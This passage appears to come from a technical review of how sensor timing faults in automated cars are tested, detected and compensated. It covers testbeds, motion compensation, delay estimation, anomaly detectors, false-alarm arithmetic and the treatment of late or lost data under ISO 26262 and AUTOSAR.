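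In *AEVisionLab*, Yeo, Garbelini and colleagues describe a security testbed that connects four cameras and several control units, all production BMW parts, over 100 Mb/s Automotive Ethernet. The cameras produced an image about every 33 ms and sent each image's packets roughly 0.1 ms apart. Because this traffic is regular, a monitor can look for departures from it.

The researchers route a link through a workstation to change or delay messages. With no deliberate delay, this detour added a median of 0.465 ms to video packets and 0.16 ms to other messages. This hardly matters for perception, since no images were lost and a car at 30 m/s moves only 1.4 cm in 0.465 ms, but it could cause clock errors. The longest delay for a non-video message was 2.16 ms. If a time message waited that long in one direction and hardly at all in the other, the receiving clock would be wrong by half the difference,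 or about 1.1 ms.

In one test by Yeo and colleagues, the rear camera's picture always reached the display three seconds late. A car reversing at a walking pace of 1.5 m/s would travel 4.5 m in that time. But they watched the picture on their own workstation, so the test does not establish that the car's screen would have shown the delayed picture without a warning, or that a driver-assistance function would have used it.

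### Real vehicles connected to a simulator

In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, a real car responds to simulated traffic. Wu and colleagues removed the wheels of a Volkswagen ID Buzz and attached its axles to a test bench that imitates road resistance. The bench measures how the van would move, and a copy of the van in the CARLA simulator moves the same way. Unlike the testbeds above, this one includes the delays of a real drivetrain and brakes.

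The simulator can still make delays look shorter than they are. Like many of the simulations mentioned earlier, it pauses while the driving software computes, because the researchers want developers to focus on the algorithm rather than hardware speed. The real van cannot pause in this way, so simulated time can fall behind real time. Suppose each step represents 50 ms but takes 80 ms to calculate. A sensor delay of 200 ms on the real van then lasts only 2.5 steps, or 125 ms of simulated time.

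An emergency-braking test used a real camera that detected a person standing in front of the van. A copy of the person appeared on the simulated road, and both the real van and its simulated copy braked. The camera ran at 5 frames a second, unsynchronized with the simulator, and the controller kept using each detection until the next one arrived. A detection could therefore age by 200 ms while in use, or by 500 ms in tests at 2 frames a second. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 2.8 m in 200 ms and 6.9 m in 500 ms.

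The measured delay before braking depended strongly on the camera's frame rate. It also rose partway through the test, when the car-following software started and competed for the same processor. This is useful to know about the whole system, but it also means the bench's own latency changes during a test.

In *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception*, Bolovinou, Hadjipavlis and colleagues (2026) used three moving cars on a test track. All three report their positions by radio every 100 ms, and two also share the objects they have detected. A copy of the track in the CARLA simulator receives these messages and can add virtual vehicles.

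In a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, the simulator itself is a source of jitter. It runs in fixed cycles, and a brief slowdown can change which cycle a message falls into. For example, if cycles are scheduled to start every 100 ms, a message that arrives 5 ms after a scheduled start normally waits 95 ms for the next cycle. If the simulator is running 10 ms late, the message gets into the current cycle instead, one cycle earlier than usual. Two runs with identical driving can therefore give different results.

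Bolovinou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot synchronize the real car with the simulation to the exact frame. They calculated their perception scores entirely in simulation, using position errors they chose, and present the track test only as a demonstration that the parts work together. They plan to run all components on a common clock and limit how far any cycle can deviate from its intended length.

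### Which questions each kind of testbed answers

The table lists what is real in each testbed and the timing question it is best suited to answer.

| Testbed | Real parts | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gracia and colleagues | Network software | Is the TSN schedule configured correctly? |
| Xu and colleagues | Two computers and a link | Do urgent messages meet their limit under load? |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Clocks, switch and pairing software | Does the software accept misaligned data after a clock fault? |
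| Yu and colleagues; Yuan and Kurdahi | Embedded computer and driving software | Which maneuvers fail when images are lost? |
| Yeo and colleagues | Production cameras, control units and links | How regular is the traffic in a real car's network? |
| Wu and colleagues | Drivetrain, brakes and one camera | How long does the car take to brake after a detection? |
| Bolovinou and colleagues | Moving cars and radio messages | Do real and simulated vehicles work together? |

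A disturbed clock produced misaligned pairs on the Raspberry Pis, misaligned data lowered detection scores on stored datasets, and lost images caused failed maneuvers on the Jetson. But each test used a different pattern of timing errors and different software, so the combined results do not give the probability that a clock fault causes a crash. Estimating that probability would require one testbed that combines a TSN network with clocks that can drift, real fusion software and a simulated car that responds to the software's decisions.

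### Separating injected jitter from the testbed's own

Every testbed has some jitter before anyone injects a fault. Gracia and colleagues measured theirs first, with all the network's gates open so that no message had to wait its turn. The timing of the virtual switches varied by about 200 µs, while the sending programs were at most about 80 ns off schedule. Taking measurements inside the switches added about 10 µs. They designed their TSN schedule to allow for 500 µs of jitter in total. On one computer, changing which processor cores ran which programs removed the most extreme delays.

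A similar approach works for a fault-injection test. It takes four measurements over the same path:

1. Without the injector, which gives the testbed's own latency and jitter.
2. With the injector connected but set to zero, as in the 0.465 ms measurement on the BMW parts. Any increase comes from the injector.
3. With a constant added delay. The average should rise by that amount and the spread should stay the same.
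4. With added jitter, while an independent clock records the delay that each message actually experienced.

If the injected jitter and the testbed's own jitter are independent, their variances add:

σ²(measured) = σ²(testbed) + σ²(injected),

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the testbed's own jitter has a standard deviation of 0.5 ms. Injecting jitter of 2 ms gives a total of 2.06 ms, so nearly all of what the test measures is the injected fault. Injecting 0.1 ms gives 0.51 ms, and the fault disappears in the background. The extremes combine differently, because the longest delays of each kind can occur together and then add in full.

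The formula fails when the two kinds of jitter interact, for example when a slightly late frame misses its slot in a TSN schedule. This is a real network effect that the test should report. The third measurement can reveal it because the average delay then rises by more than the injected amount.

The fourth measurement matters because an injector may not deliver the delay it is set to. After Hirofuchi worked around the driver error on the Intel card, about 99% of the intervals between scheduled frames were within 300 ns of the target, but occasional ones were still off by about 2 µs. These errors are negligible for perception tests, since a car at 30 m/s moves 0.06 mm in 2 µs, but they are too large for TSN functions that depend on timing accurate to a few nanoseconds.

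The measuring instrument also needs checking, and Hirofuchi did this in two ways. In one, a separate circuit board sent 50,000 frames back to back, so the frame length determined the true interval between them. The intervals between the card's receive timestamps varied by at most 6 ns. This method does not require the two devices' clocks to agree, because it uses only the differences between successive timestamps.

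For the second check, the card sent frames to the board, and Hirofuchi compared the card's sending times with the board's arrival times. The two clocks ran at slightly different rates, so the difference between them grew steadily. After he removed that trend, the remaining variation was 4.6 ns. This method measures jitter well, but the correction removes any constant delay along with the clock offset, so the method cannot measure how long a message took in total.

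Instruments made for Automotive Ethernet reach similar precision. In 2020, Automotive Testing Technology International described a device that connects into a 100 Mb/s link to record its traffic. The device adds 1.5 µs of delay. Its manufacturer and an oscilloscope maker found that this delay varied by only about 10 ns, which makes it easy to subtract.

Network instruments are already far better than perception work requires, and the larger uncertainty comes from the computers and simulators. Wu and colleagues saw latency change when another program started, and Bolovinou and colleagues saw it change when the simulator slowed down. A baseline measured in the morning may therefore not apply in the afternoon. Mixing runs with and without the fault in random order keeps a gradual change in the testbed from looking like an effect of the fault. Recording both real and simulated time in every run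 shows whether the simulator kept up.

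## How timing faults are detected and compensated in the vehicle

Unlike a testbed, a car on the road usually can't check timestamps against an independent clock, so its software has to work with the timestamps, the content of the sensor data and the car's measured motion.

### Moving LiDAR points to a common moment

Motion compensation calculates where each LiDAR point would have appeared if the sensor had measured it at a different moment, such as the time of the camera image. Fan and colleagues write this as

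*X*(*T*_C) = *H*(*T*_C ← *T*ᵢ) × *X*(*T*ᵢ).

*X* is the point's position relative to the car, *T*ᵢ is the time of the point, and *T*_C is the time of the image. *H* describes how the car moved and turned between those two times. *NM-LIO* (2026) finds *H* by starting from the car's last known position and speed and adding up the accelerations and rotations that an inertial sensor has measured since then.

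Suppose a car drives straight at 20 m/s and measures a point 30 m in front of it, 50 ms before the camera takes an image. The car covers 1 m in that time, so the software moves the point to 29 m. This is correct if the point is on a parked car. But if it is on a car ahead that is also travelling at 20 m/s, the true distance is still 30 m, and the correction has created a 1 m error.

This happens because *H* contains only the car's own motion, so compensation treats everything else as stationary. The position error is the time difference multiplied by the object's speed relative to the car without compensation, or by its speed over the ground with compensation. Compensation therefore removes the error for parked cars, halves it for an oncoming car at equal speed, and increases it for traffic moving along with the car.

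Motion compensation also depends on choosing the right image for each object. Li and colleagues recorded *CATS-V2V* with two cars whose clocks agreed to within 1 ms, but a LiDAR scan takes 100 ms, so no single image matches all of it. They projected labeled three-dimensional boxes onto the images and compared them with hand-drawn boxes. When they paired each scan with the image closest to its timestamp, 39% of the boxes reached an IoU of 0.5. Choosing each camera's image by when the laser swept its view raised this to 58%, and choosing an image for each object by the average time of its points gave 59%. These results come from one recording, and box centers were still off by an average of 50 pixels with the best method, so timing was not the only source of error.

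### Correcting for the motion of other road users

To correct the measurements of a moving object, the software also needs the object's velocity. *Lidar with Velocity* (2021) describes a method that first removes the effect of the car's own motion, then finds moving objects in the camera image and estimates each one's velocity from the camera and LiDAR together.

Radar directly measures the part of this velocity that points towards or away from the sensor. According to *Ego-Motion Estimation and Dynamic Motion Separation from 3D Point Clouds* (2023), this is enough to correct the positions of vehicles driving in the same or the opposite direction, but few objects move only along the line of sight. A cyclist crossing directly ahead at 5 m/s has almost no speed towards the radar, so this measurement leaves the 0.5 m error after 100 ms uncorrected.

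*AsyncBEV*, developed by Wang and colleagues, uses a neural network to compare camera and LiDAR features on a map seen from above and predict a velocity for each cell. The software multiplies that velocity by the known time difference and shifts the late features by the result. A version that predicted the shift directly did worse, probably because the multiplication guarantees a shift of zero when the sensors are synchronized. With a time difference of 0.5 s, *AsyncBEV* improved the nuScenes detection score for moving objects by 16.6% for the detector CMT and 11.9% for UniBEV, compared with correcting only for the car's own motion.

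Software can also correct the output instead of the input, by moving each tracked object forward to the present:

*p*(*t* + τ) = *p*(*t*) + *v* × τ.

The streaming forecasters described earlier use this step or a learned version of it. The result becomes less certain as τ grows. If the tracker estimates a car's position to within 0.2 m and its speed to within 1 m/s (one standard deviation each), with independent errors, the position uncertainty after 300 ms is √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 m. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² during that time, the prediction is off by another 0.27 m.

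All these corrections calculate the time difference from the timestamps. In the earlier example, where the LiDAR clock runs 60 ms ahead, they would remove only 20 cm of a 2 m error.

### Estimating an unknown constant delay

When a delay is constant but nobody has measured it, software can find it by shifting one sensor's data in time until they agree with another's. *Ultra-Fusion* (2026) applies this to a LiDAR and an inertial sensor. The inertial sensor measures directly how fast the vehicle turns, and the change from one LiDAR scan to the next gives a second estimate. In its simplest form, the method looks for the shift δ that maximizes

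Σ |ω_inertial(*t*ᵢ)| × |ω_LiDAR(*t*ᵢ + δ)|,

where ω is the rate of turning. If a bend begins at 10.00 s in the inertial data and at 10.08 s in the LiDAR data, the best shift is 80 ms. On a straight road at constant speed there is nothing to match and every shift fits about equally well. *Ultra-Fusion* therefore updates its estimate only when the vehicle is moving enough, and only if the new value fits the data well and agrees with other recent values.

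*Radar-Inertial Odometry with Online Spatio-Temporal Calibration via Continuous-Time IMU Modeling* (2026) compares three methods of estimating delay on one radar recording. The estimates were 113.6, 115.5 and 118.0 ms, a spread of 4.4 ms, in which a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 13 cm. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than a comparison with a known delay, because a flaw in the recording would affect all three.

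Kodaira, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested *SST-Calib*, a method for estimating the delay between a camera and a LiDAR, against known delays. A delay makes no difference while the car stands still, so the method uses stationary data to work out how the two sensors are mounted relative to each other. Once the car moves, the method estimates its velocity from successive images and shifts the LiDAR points by velocity × delay. It then adjusts the delay until the points that belong to cars cover the pixels that belong to cars. On KITTI data, the average error was 3.4 ms for a delay of 100 ms, 13.5 ms for 200 ms and 23.3 ms for 300 ms. At 30 m/s, correcting the 300 ms delay with that average error reduces the displacement from 9 m to 0.7 m. The shift uses only the recording car's velocity, so many other moving cars could bias the estimate.

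The movement of other objects can help the software correct timing errors if it knows their paths. *Beyond Vehicle-Centric Data* (2026) aligns a vehicle's recordings with those of roadside sensors, using static surfaces to correct the alignment in space and moving objects to correct it in time.

A clock that runs at the wrong rate needs a second parameter. The software fits a straight line,

true time = *a* × device time + *b*,

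in which *a* corrects the rate and *b* the offset. *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses such a fit for microphones whose clock does not follow the network's. The researchers burst balloons in view of a camera, which gave them events that both kinds of sensor recorded.

Some timing offsets fluctuate instead of growing steadily. *PA-LVIO* (2026) treats the LiDAR's offset as constant but allows the camera's offset to change slowly while driving, because the exposure time changes with the light.

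Unlike methods that rely on timestamps, these methods can correct a constant timestamp error without knowing how much of it comes from clock offset and how much from delay before stamping. They cannot correct jitter before stamping because they estimate only the average delay.

### Learned alignment with inertial data 0.1 and 0.2 s late

*DAP-Pose* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to find the delay as part of estimating the car's own movement from camera images, inertial data and satellite positions. For each image or satellite position, the network examines overlapping stretches of inertial data and selects the one whose features match best. The correctly aligned stretch serves as the right answer during training, so the method needs synchronized recordings for training.

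The method was tested on three KITTI drives by delaying the inertial data. The table gives position error as a percentage of the distance driven. VIFT is an earlier network that uses only images and inertial data.

| Inertial data late by | Model | Position error (%) | Rotation error (° per 100 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | DAP-Pose, no alignment | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 s | VIFT | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| | DAP-Pose, no alignment | 1.81 | 0.75 |
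| | DAP-Pose, with alignment | 1.39 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 s | VIFT | 2.92 | 1.26 |
| | DAP-Pose, no alignment | 2.55 | 1.05 |
| | DAP-Pose, with alignment | 1.37 | 0.55 |

Alignment removed 84% of the position error added by a 0.1 s delay and 95% of that added by a 0.2 s delay. On one drive, the result was slightly better with late data than with on-time data, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Both delays were fixed and equal to a whole number of image intervals, so the test does not cover jitter. There is also no result for the alignment step with on-time data, where a wrong choice could do harm.

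### Training a detector on stale data at Zoox

Fan and colleagues at Zoox trained a detector to handle late data. They first examined a 30-minute recording from a busy drive. Normally, the image is timestamped up to 100 ms before the LiDAR scan ends. In the recording, either the image or the scan was sometimes one frame too old.

The detector processes one camera image at a time, together with the LiDAR and radar points that fall within it. It first uses motion compensation to align every point with the time of the image. It then adds the time offset *T*_C − *T*ᵢ to each point's inputs, alongside position and reflection strength. The network can learn from this offset how much to rely on the point's position.

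The second part of the method is artificially stale training data:

1. Keep the LiDAR scan and the labeled boxes as they are.
2. Calculate when the matching image should have been taken, from the angle between the camera's direction and the end of the laser's sweep.
3. Add a random shift of up to 100 ms in either direction.
4. Fetch the image closest to the shifted time, which may be the right one, the one before or the one after.
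5. Shift the radar data separately by another random amount.

When images are 100 ms apart, about half of these examples still get the right image. Fan and colleagues used them to enlarge the original dataset by only 1.25%. A share of around 1% worked best, and at around 20% the detector got worse on both on-time and late data.

The next table shows recall and F1 score in percent on Zoox's own data. Both models received the time offsets and differed only in their training data. "Cyclists" includes motorcyclists.

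| Camera image | Training | Cyclists: recall | F1 | Cars: recall | F1 | Pedestrians: recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | ordinary | 54.0 | 32.1 | 74.5 | 52.8 | 37.6 | 28.2 |
| On time | with stale data | 53.6 | 30.8 | 74.6 | 52.4 | 37.5 | 28.5 |
| 100 ms late | ordinary | 22.9 | 14.1 | 45.6 | 36.6 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 100 ms late | with stale data | 51.3 | 32.1 | 73.7 | 52.1 | 34.4 | 26.8 |
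| Removed | ordinary | 48.1 | 30.9 | 69.6 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.1 |

When an image arrived late, the detector with ordinary training missed most of the pedestrians it had otherwise found. Training on stale data prevented nearly all of this loss, but lowered the F1 score on data that arrived on time by about one point for cyclists and less for cars.

Small objects may be more sensitive to misalignment, as Fan and colleagues conclude, but a pedestrian walks only about 15 cm in 100 ms, and motion compensation had already removed the effect of the car's own movement. The time offsets themselves may have caused part of the loss. Points in a camera's view normally have offsets close to zero, because the camera fires as the laser sweeps past. A late image shifts them all to about −100 ms, a value that was very rare in the ordinary model's training data. Testing a model without the offsets would settle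 this and show how much they contribute to the improvement.

The published results cover delayed camera data but not delayed LiDAR data, which harmed perception more in most of the tests described earlier. The method also needs correct timestamps because it uses them to calculate both the motion compensation and the time offsets.

### Comparing content instead of timestamps

A wrong timestamp leaves the content of the data unchanged, so software can look for disagreement between what the camera and the LiDAR show. Shahriar and colleagues built a simple detector that does this. A neural network converts each image and each scan into a list of numbers, so that an image and a scan from the same moment get similar lists. The software then builds a 3 × 3 table of similarities between the last three images and the last three scans. A one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary of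 normal data and flags whatever falls outside it, classifies the table as normal or abnormal.

The detector's performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen faulty case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector reached 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes for constant delays, and 0.92 and 0.88 respectively for random delays. Random delays are harder to detect because some of the data briefly line up again by chance. The normal training data came from the first half of the same test set, so the detector may perform worse in unfamiliar places.

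*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further in a system called AION. Successive images look much alike, so the network should not learn to treat an image from 100 ms ago as completely different from the current one. AION's training therefore penalizes similarity between an image and a scan more heavily the further apart in time they are.

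AION then uses dynamic time warping to find the path with the highest total through the table of similarities. If the sensors are synchronized, each image matches the scan with the same number and the path runs along the diagonal. If the LiDAR is late, the best matches lie to one side of the diagonal and the path bends. The further the path is from the diagonal, the higher the anomaly score. The calculation takes 3.26 ms on an older desktop graphics card and can run alongside the detector.

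The table shows results on nuScenes for seven kinds of fault. The detection rate is the share of faulty windows (short sequences of data) that AION flags while flagging fewer than 1% of normal windows.

| Fault | LiDAR only: AUROC | Detection rate | Both sensors: AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame repeated | 0.98 | 49% | 0.10 | 0.3% |
| Random old frames | 0.96 | 35% | 0.94 | 37% |
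| Jitter | 0.93 | 29% | 0.91 | 29% |
| Frames in reverse order | 0.96 | 35% | 0.51 | 0.9% |
| Short bursts of repeated frames | 0.95 | 33% | 0.94 | 33% |
| Growing delay | 0.95 | 37% | 0.94 | 42% |
| Delays from processor scheduling | 0.95 | 37% | 0.94 | 36% |

AION fails when both sensors repeat a frame from the same moment, because the old image and the old scan still match. An AUROC of 0.10 is far worse than guessing and means that the faulty data usually look more normal than the normal data. The average of 0.92 that Shahriar and colleagues report for faults in both sensors leaves out repeated and reversed frames. With those frames included, the average over both datasets is 0.75. They suggest adding inertial data or messages from the car's other control units. If the wheel speed is 20 m/s while the camera and LiDAR both show an unchanging street, the frames must be old.

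The detection rates are much less impressive than the AUROC values because AUROC averages over all alarm thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues call these rates preliminary, and at least one looks wrong. On KITTI, they report that AION detected 100% of reversed frames in both sensors with an AUROC of 0.52, but detecting every reversed frame at a false-alarm rate below 1% would require an AUROC of at least 0.99.

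The researchers also ran AION on their Raspberry Pi testbed. Its anomaly score rose when they disturbed the shared clock and fell again afterwards, which shows that the method responds to a real clock fault. They do not give a detection rate for that test.

### What a false-alarm rate means at 10 decisions a second

At 10 decisions a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 360 false alarms an hour. To have only one an hour, the rate would have to be 1 in 36,000.

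Real faults are presumably much rarer. Suppose the LiDAR is late for 10 seconds once in 100 hours of driving. AION would make 100 decisions during the fault and, at the average rate in the table, raise about 36 correct alarms. Over the same 100 hours it would raise 36,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but misses more short faults. If decisions were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once every 28 hours, but the system would detect a one-second fault only about a quarter of the time, compared with 99% when a single alarm is enough. Real decisions are not independent, because successive windows show nearly the same scene. A street that causes one false alarm will probably cause several in a row, so false alarms would be more frequent than this calculation suggests.

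### Simple timing monitors

Cheaper checks look only at the messages' timing and numbering:

- A rate check counts messages per second and finds a sensor that has slowed down or is losing data.
- An age check subtracts the timestamp from the current time and rejects data that are too old.
- An order check looks for timestamps or sequence numbers that go backwards, repeat or skip.
- A timeout raises an alarm when no message has arrived for a set time.

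All four checks can miss a wrong clock. Suppose a scan takes 80 ms to arrive and the LiDAR's clock is 60 ms ahead. The age check calculates an age of 20 ms and accepts the scan. A lower limit on age would catch this fault. If the network and driver program need at least 50 ms to deliver a scan, engineers can treat a calculated age of 20 ms as a clock error.

Shahriar and colleagues compared AION with a monitor that measures how irregular the intervals between timestamps are:

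variance of the intervals / (average interval)².

Its AUROC was often below 0.8 on KITTI and below 0.7 on nuScenes. A constant delay does not change the intervals, and slow clock drift changes them less than ordinary jitter does. When a clock jumps by 60 ms, one interval is wrong and all later ones look normal, so the monitor has to keep a record of the jump.

A simple monitor is still worth having for the faults it can see. A stopped sensor or a repeated sequence number is easy to recognize without a neural network and causes few false alarms. (The next section covers the counters and checksums that AUTOSAR adds to messages for this purpose.)

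### Which method handles which fault

| Method | Constant delay | Jitter | Wrong clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion compensation, forward prediction, *AsyncBEV* | Corrects it if known | Corrects it if timestamps are true | Makes a wrong correction |
| Delay estimation from data | Corrects it even if unknown | Corrects only the average | Corrects a steady or slowly changing offset |
| *DAP-Pose* | Corrects most of it at 0.1 and 0.2 s | Untested | Should work for a constant offset, but untested |
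| Zoox's stale training data | Tolerates a camera delay of 100 ms | Should tolerate up to about one frame if timestamps are true | Untested, and the time offsets would be wrong |
| Rate, age, order and timeout checks | Detect excessive age | Detect gaps and large variations | Detect jumps and impossible ages |
| AION | Can detect it if it misaligns the sensors | Detects some of it | Can detect it if it misaligns the sensors |

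Delay estimation and AION complement each other. An estimator needs time and enough movement to find an offset, so it suits slow drift, while AION can react to a sudden change within a few frames. The estimate can also warn of a fault. If a LiDAR's estimated offset jumps to 60 ms after months at 2 ms, correcting it may keep the car driving safely, but a workshop should still find the cause.

### Responding to a detected fault

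The right response to a suspected timing fault depends on how often the detector raises false alarms. AION withholds a perception result when the anomaly score is too high. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the planner loses one good result every 10 seconds and has to predict from the previous one for another 100 ms. That is tolerable, but emergency braking every 10 seconds would not be.

Holding back results also works only for short faults. Fan and colleagues point out that skipping detection delays every later step, and that the car cannot keep doing it if one sensor stays late. Dropping the late sensor avoids this. In their table, the ordinary model found 69.6% of the cars without a camera, while the stale-trained model found 73.7% with a late image. The ordinary model found slightly more pedestrians. It could work without the camera because its training had blanked out one sensor's features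 in 20% of cases. Dropping the LiDAR did much more harm than dropping the camera.

Fan and colleagues recommend using late data up to a limit of, for example, 150 ms and dropping the sensor beyond that. They tested only a 100 ms delay, so engineers would have to find the right limit for each detector and sensor. The rule also works only if the car can identify which sensor is late and by how much. If AION detects a mismatch between an image and a scan, either could be the old one, and the car needs a third source, such as its measured motion, to identify which.

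If neither correction nor dropping a sensor is enough, the car can drive more cautiously. Shahriar and colleagues suggest giving a suspect sensor less weight, then slowing down, leaving more space or handing over some of the driving. Slowing down reduces the apparent displacement of stationary objects and shortens the braking distance, but it does not reduce the displacement caused by other road users' own movement.

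Stopping is the last resort and carries its own risk. A car that stops in a motorway lane because of a false alarm obstructs the traffic behind it. To reach the hard shoulder, it has to rely on the same sensors it has just flagged as unreliable.

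## How functional-safety standards treat late, lost and repeated data

A car must detect a timing fault and respond before the fault causes harm. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, gives carmakers a method for deciding how quickly the car must respond and how rigorously they must develop the parts involved. It does not set a maximum latency or clock error for perception.

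### Malfunctions, integrity levels and safety goals

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a LiDAR that stops sending scans. It does not cover hazards from a detector that works as designed but is too slow for motorway traffic. The next section deals with such cases.

Engineers start by asking what could happen if a function failed in a given driving situation. They rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in that situation and how easily the people involved could still avoid harm. These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. If the risk is low enough, ordinary quality management (QM) is sufficient and no ASIL applies.

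Each hazard leads to a safety goal, such as "the car must brake for a vehicle in its lane". The goal's ASIL passes down to the parts that achieve it, which can include the LiDAR, the network, the fusion computer and the brakes. A higher ASIL requires stricter development and testing.

The second edition of ISO 26262, from December 2018, is still in force. ISO confirmed Part 6, on software, in 2024 and now lists it for revision. On October 14, 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, on supporting processes, and it gives the same date for Part 5, on hardware. The consultancy Omnex (2026) had expected this stage in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028, so these two parts are about a year ahead of its forecast. Omnex also listed "runtime assurance (real-time risk timing)" among the gaps the committees should fill.

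### The fault-tolerant time interval

AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) applies the 2018 edition to messages between a car's computers. It defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the longest time a fault can be active before a hazard occurs. Detection time runs from the fault to its detection, and reaction time from there until the car switches to a safe state or starts an emergency operation. Both have to fit into the interval:

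detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval.

AUTOSAR writes this with an equals sign, which describes the slowest design that is still acceptable.

The interval depends on the driving situation as well as the fault. A frozen LiDAR may do no harm for minutes in a parked car but can cause a crash within a second in dense traffic. Engineers therefore have to find the shortest interval across all the situations where the car will use the function.

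### A time budget for a frozen LiDAR stream

Suppose a car follows a van at 50 km/h with a gap of 20 m. The LiDAR freezes immediately after a good scan, just as the van starts braking at 8 m/s². The car keeps its speed until it responds, then brakes at 4 m/s². For simplicity, no other sensor detects the van's braking.

The van needs 12.1 m to stop. The car needs 24.1 m, plus the distance it covers before braking. It just avoids the van if it starts braking after a time *t* that satisfies

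13.9 × *t* + 24.1 = 20 + 12.1,

which gives about 570 ms. After that, braking at 4 m/s² can no longer prevent the crash, so the example uses 570 ms as the fault-tolerant time interval.

The fusion computer checks for a new scan every 100 ms, just after one is due. It declares the stream invalid when fewer than three of the last five checks have succeeded. The durations in the table are assumptions.

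| Step | Duration (ms) | Time since the last good scan (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Last good scan reaches the fusion computer | 80 | 80 |
| Next check finds no new scan | 100 | 180 |
| Two more checks fail, and the stream becomes invalid | 200 | 380 |
| Planner decides to brake | 50 | 430 |
| Controller sends the command in its next cycle | 30 | 460 |
| Brakes build up pressure | 150 | 610 |

Detection takes 380 ms and reaction 230 ms, 40 ms too long in total. The car hits the stopped van at about 7 km/h.

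If the software instead requires four successes in five checks, two failures make the stream invalid. Braking then starts after 510 ms, with 60 ms to spare, but false alarms become more common. If 1% of scans go missing independently of each other, two failures within five checks occur about every four minutes, compared with every 4.7 hours for three. A LiDAR that delivers 20 scans a second would shorten the detection time without this increase in false alarms, if the checks also ran twice as often.

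AUTOSAR suggests calculating the detection time of such a rule as

(number of checks − required successes) × time between checks.

For the original rule, this gives (5 − 3) × 100 = 200 ms. The formula counts from the first failed check, so it leaves out the 80 ms the last good scan takes to arrive and the 100 ms until the next check. An engineer who used 200 ms in the budget would calculate a total of 430 ms and believe the design had 140 ms to spare.

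AUTOSAR also advises running the check at least once within the fault-tolerant time interval. That is not often enough here, because a check after 570 ms would leave no time to react. Even if a single failure triggered braking, the software would have to detect it within 340 ms of the last good scan.

### Communication faults and freedom from interference

A frozen stream is one of several ways communication between computers can fail. AUTOSAR lists the faults a safety design should consider and refers to an annex of ISO 26262 Part 6 on elements that share a communication system. The table shows these faults and the main checks AUTOSAR assigns to them.

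| Fault | What happens | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same message arrives more than once | Counter |
| Loss | A message, or part of it, never arrives | Counter |
| Delay | A message arrives later than expected | Counter |
| Wrong order | Messages arrive in a different order from the one in which they left | Counter |
| Insertion | An extra or unexpected message appears | Identifier |
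| Wrong addressing | A message comes from the wrong sender or reaches the wrong receiver | Identifier |
| Masquerade | The receiver accepts a false message as genuine | Identifier and checksum |
| Corruption | The content changes on the way | Checksum |
| Inconsistent content | Receivers get different content from the same sender | Checksum |
| Partial delivery | Only some of the receivers get the message | Counter |
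| Blocked channel | A device cannot use the network | Counter |

The annex concerns freedom from interference, the principle that a fault in one piece of software must not cause a more safety-critical one to fail. For example, a program that displays a map must not use so much processor time that the braking program misses its deadline. The British Standards Institution's contents list for a 2016 draft of Part 6 marks the annex as informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

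On the Volkswagen test bench described earlier, the delay before braking rose when another program competed for the same processor. Checks on messages can detect a late result, but they cannot prevent the delay. To do that, engineers have to reserve processor time for safety-critical programs or limit how long other programs may run. The priorities and time-aware gates of TSN serve the same purpose on the network.

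### How AUTOSAR end-to-end protection works

End-to-end protection lets the receiving program check a message without trusting the network and software in between. The sender adds a short header to each message, and the receiver uses it for four checks:

- The counter starts at 0 and rises by one with every message. After its maximum, which is 255 for an 8-bit counter, it starts again at 0.
- The checksum is a number calculated from the header and the content. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result means that some bits have changed.
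- The identifier names the kind of data and should be unique within the car's network. If a switch sends the rear LiDAR's scans to a program that expects the front LiDAR's, the identifier reveals the mistake.
- The timeout has no field of its own. The receiver looks for new data at regular intervals and treats a missing message or an unchanged counter as a lack of new data.

AUTOSAR considers these checks adequate for communication up to ASIL D. They place no safety requirements on the layers between sender and receiver, so a carmaker does not have to develop every software driver and network switch to ASIL D just to detect corrupted messages. But the carmaker still has to show that the chosen set of checks, called a profile, detects enough errors in its own network.

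The profiles suit messages of different sizes. AUTOSAR suggests a limit of 32 bytes for Profiles 1 and 2, 4 kilobytes for Profiles 4, 5 and 6, and 4 megabytes for Profile 7. The 2.3-megabyte camera image from the earlier queueing example therefore needs Profile 7, while a brake command fits any of them.

Corruption can also look like a timing fault. Ethernet devices use a checksum to detect damaged frames and discard them before end-to-end protection can examine them. If one damaged frame makes a camera image incomplete and the software drops the image, the receiver detects only that no new image has arrived.

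Receivers usually tolerate small gaps in the counter. Engineers set the largest jump that counts as normal, and this limit has to suit how often the receiver reads. A program that reads a 30 Hz camera ten times a second normally finds the counter three higher each time, so its limit must be at least three. The network can then lose two of every three images without triggering an alarm, and the program may receive an image up to 67 ms older than the newest one it should have had.

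The timeout works only if the program checks it on a timer. AUTOSAR warns that without regular checks, loss and delay may go undetected. Much robotics software instead runs when a message arrives, as the ROS 2 synchronizers do. If the check is part of that code, it does not run when the LiDAR stops sending data.

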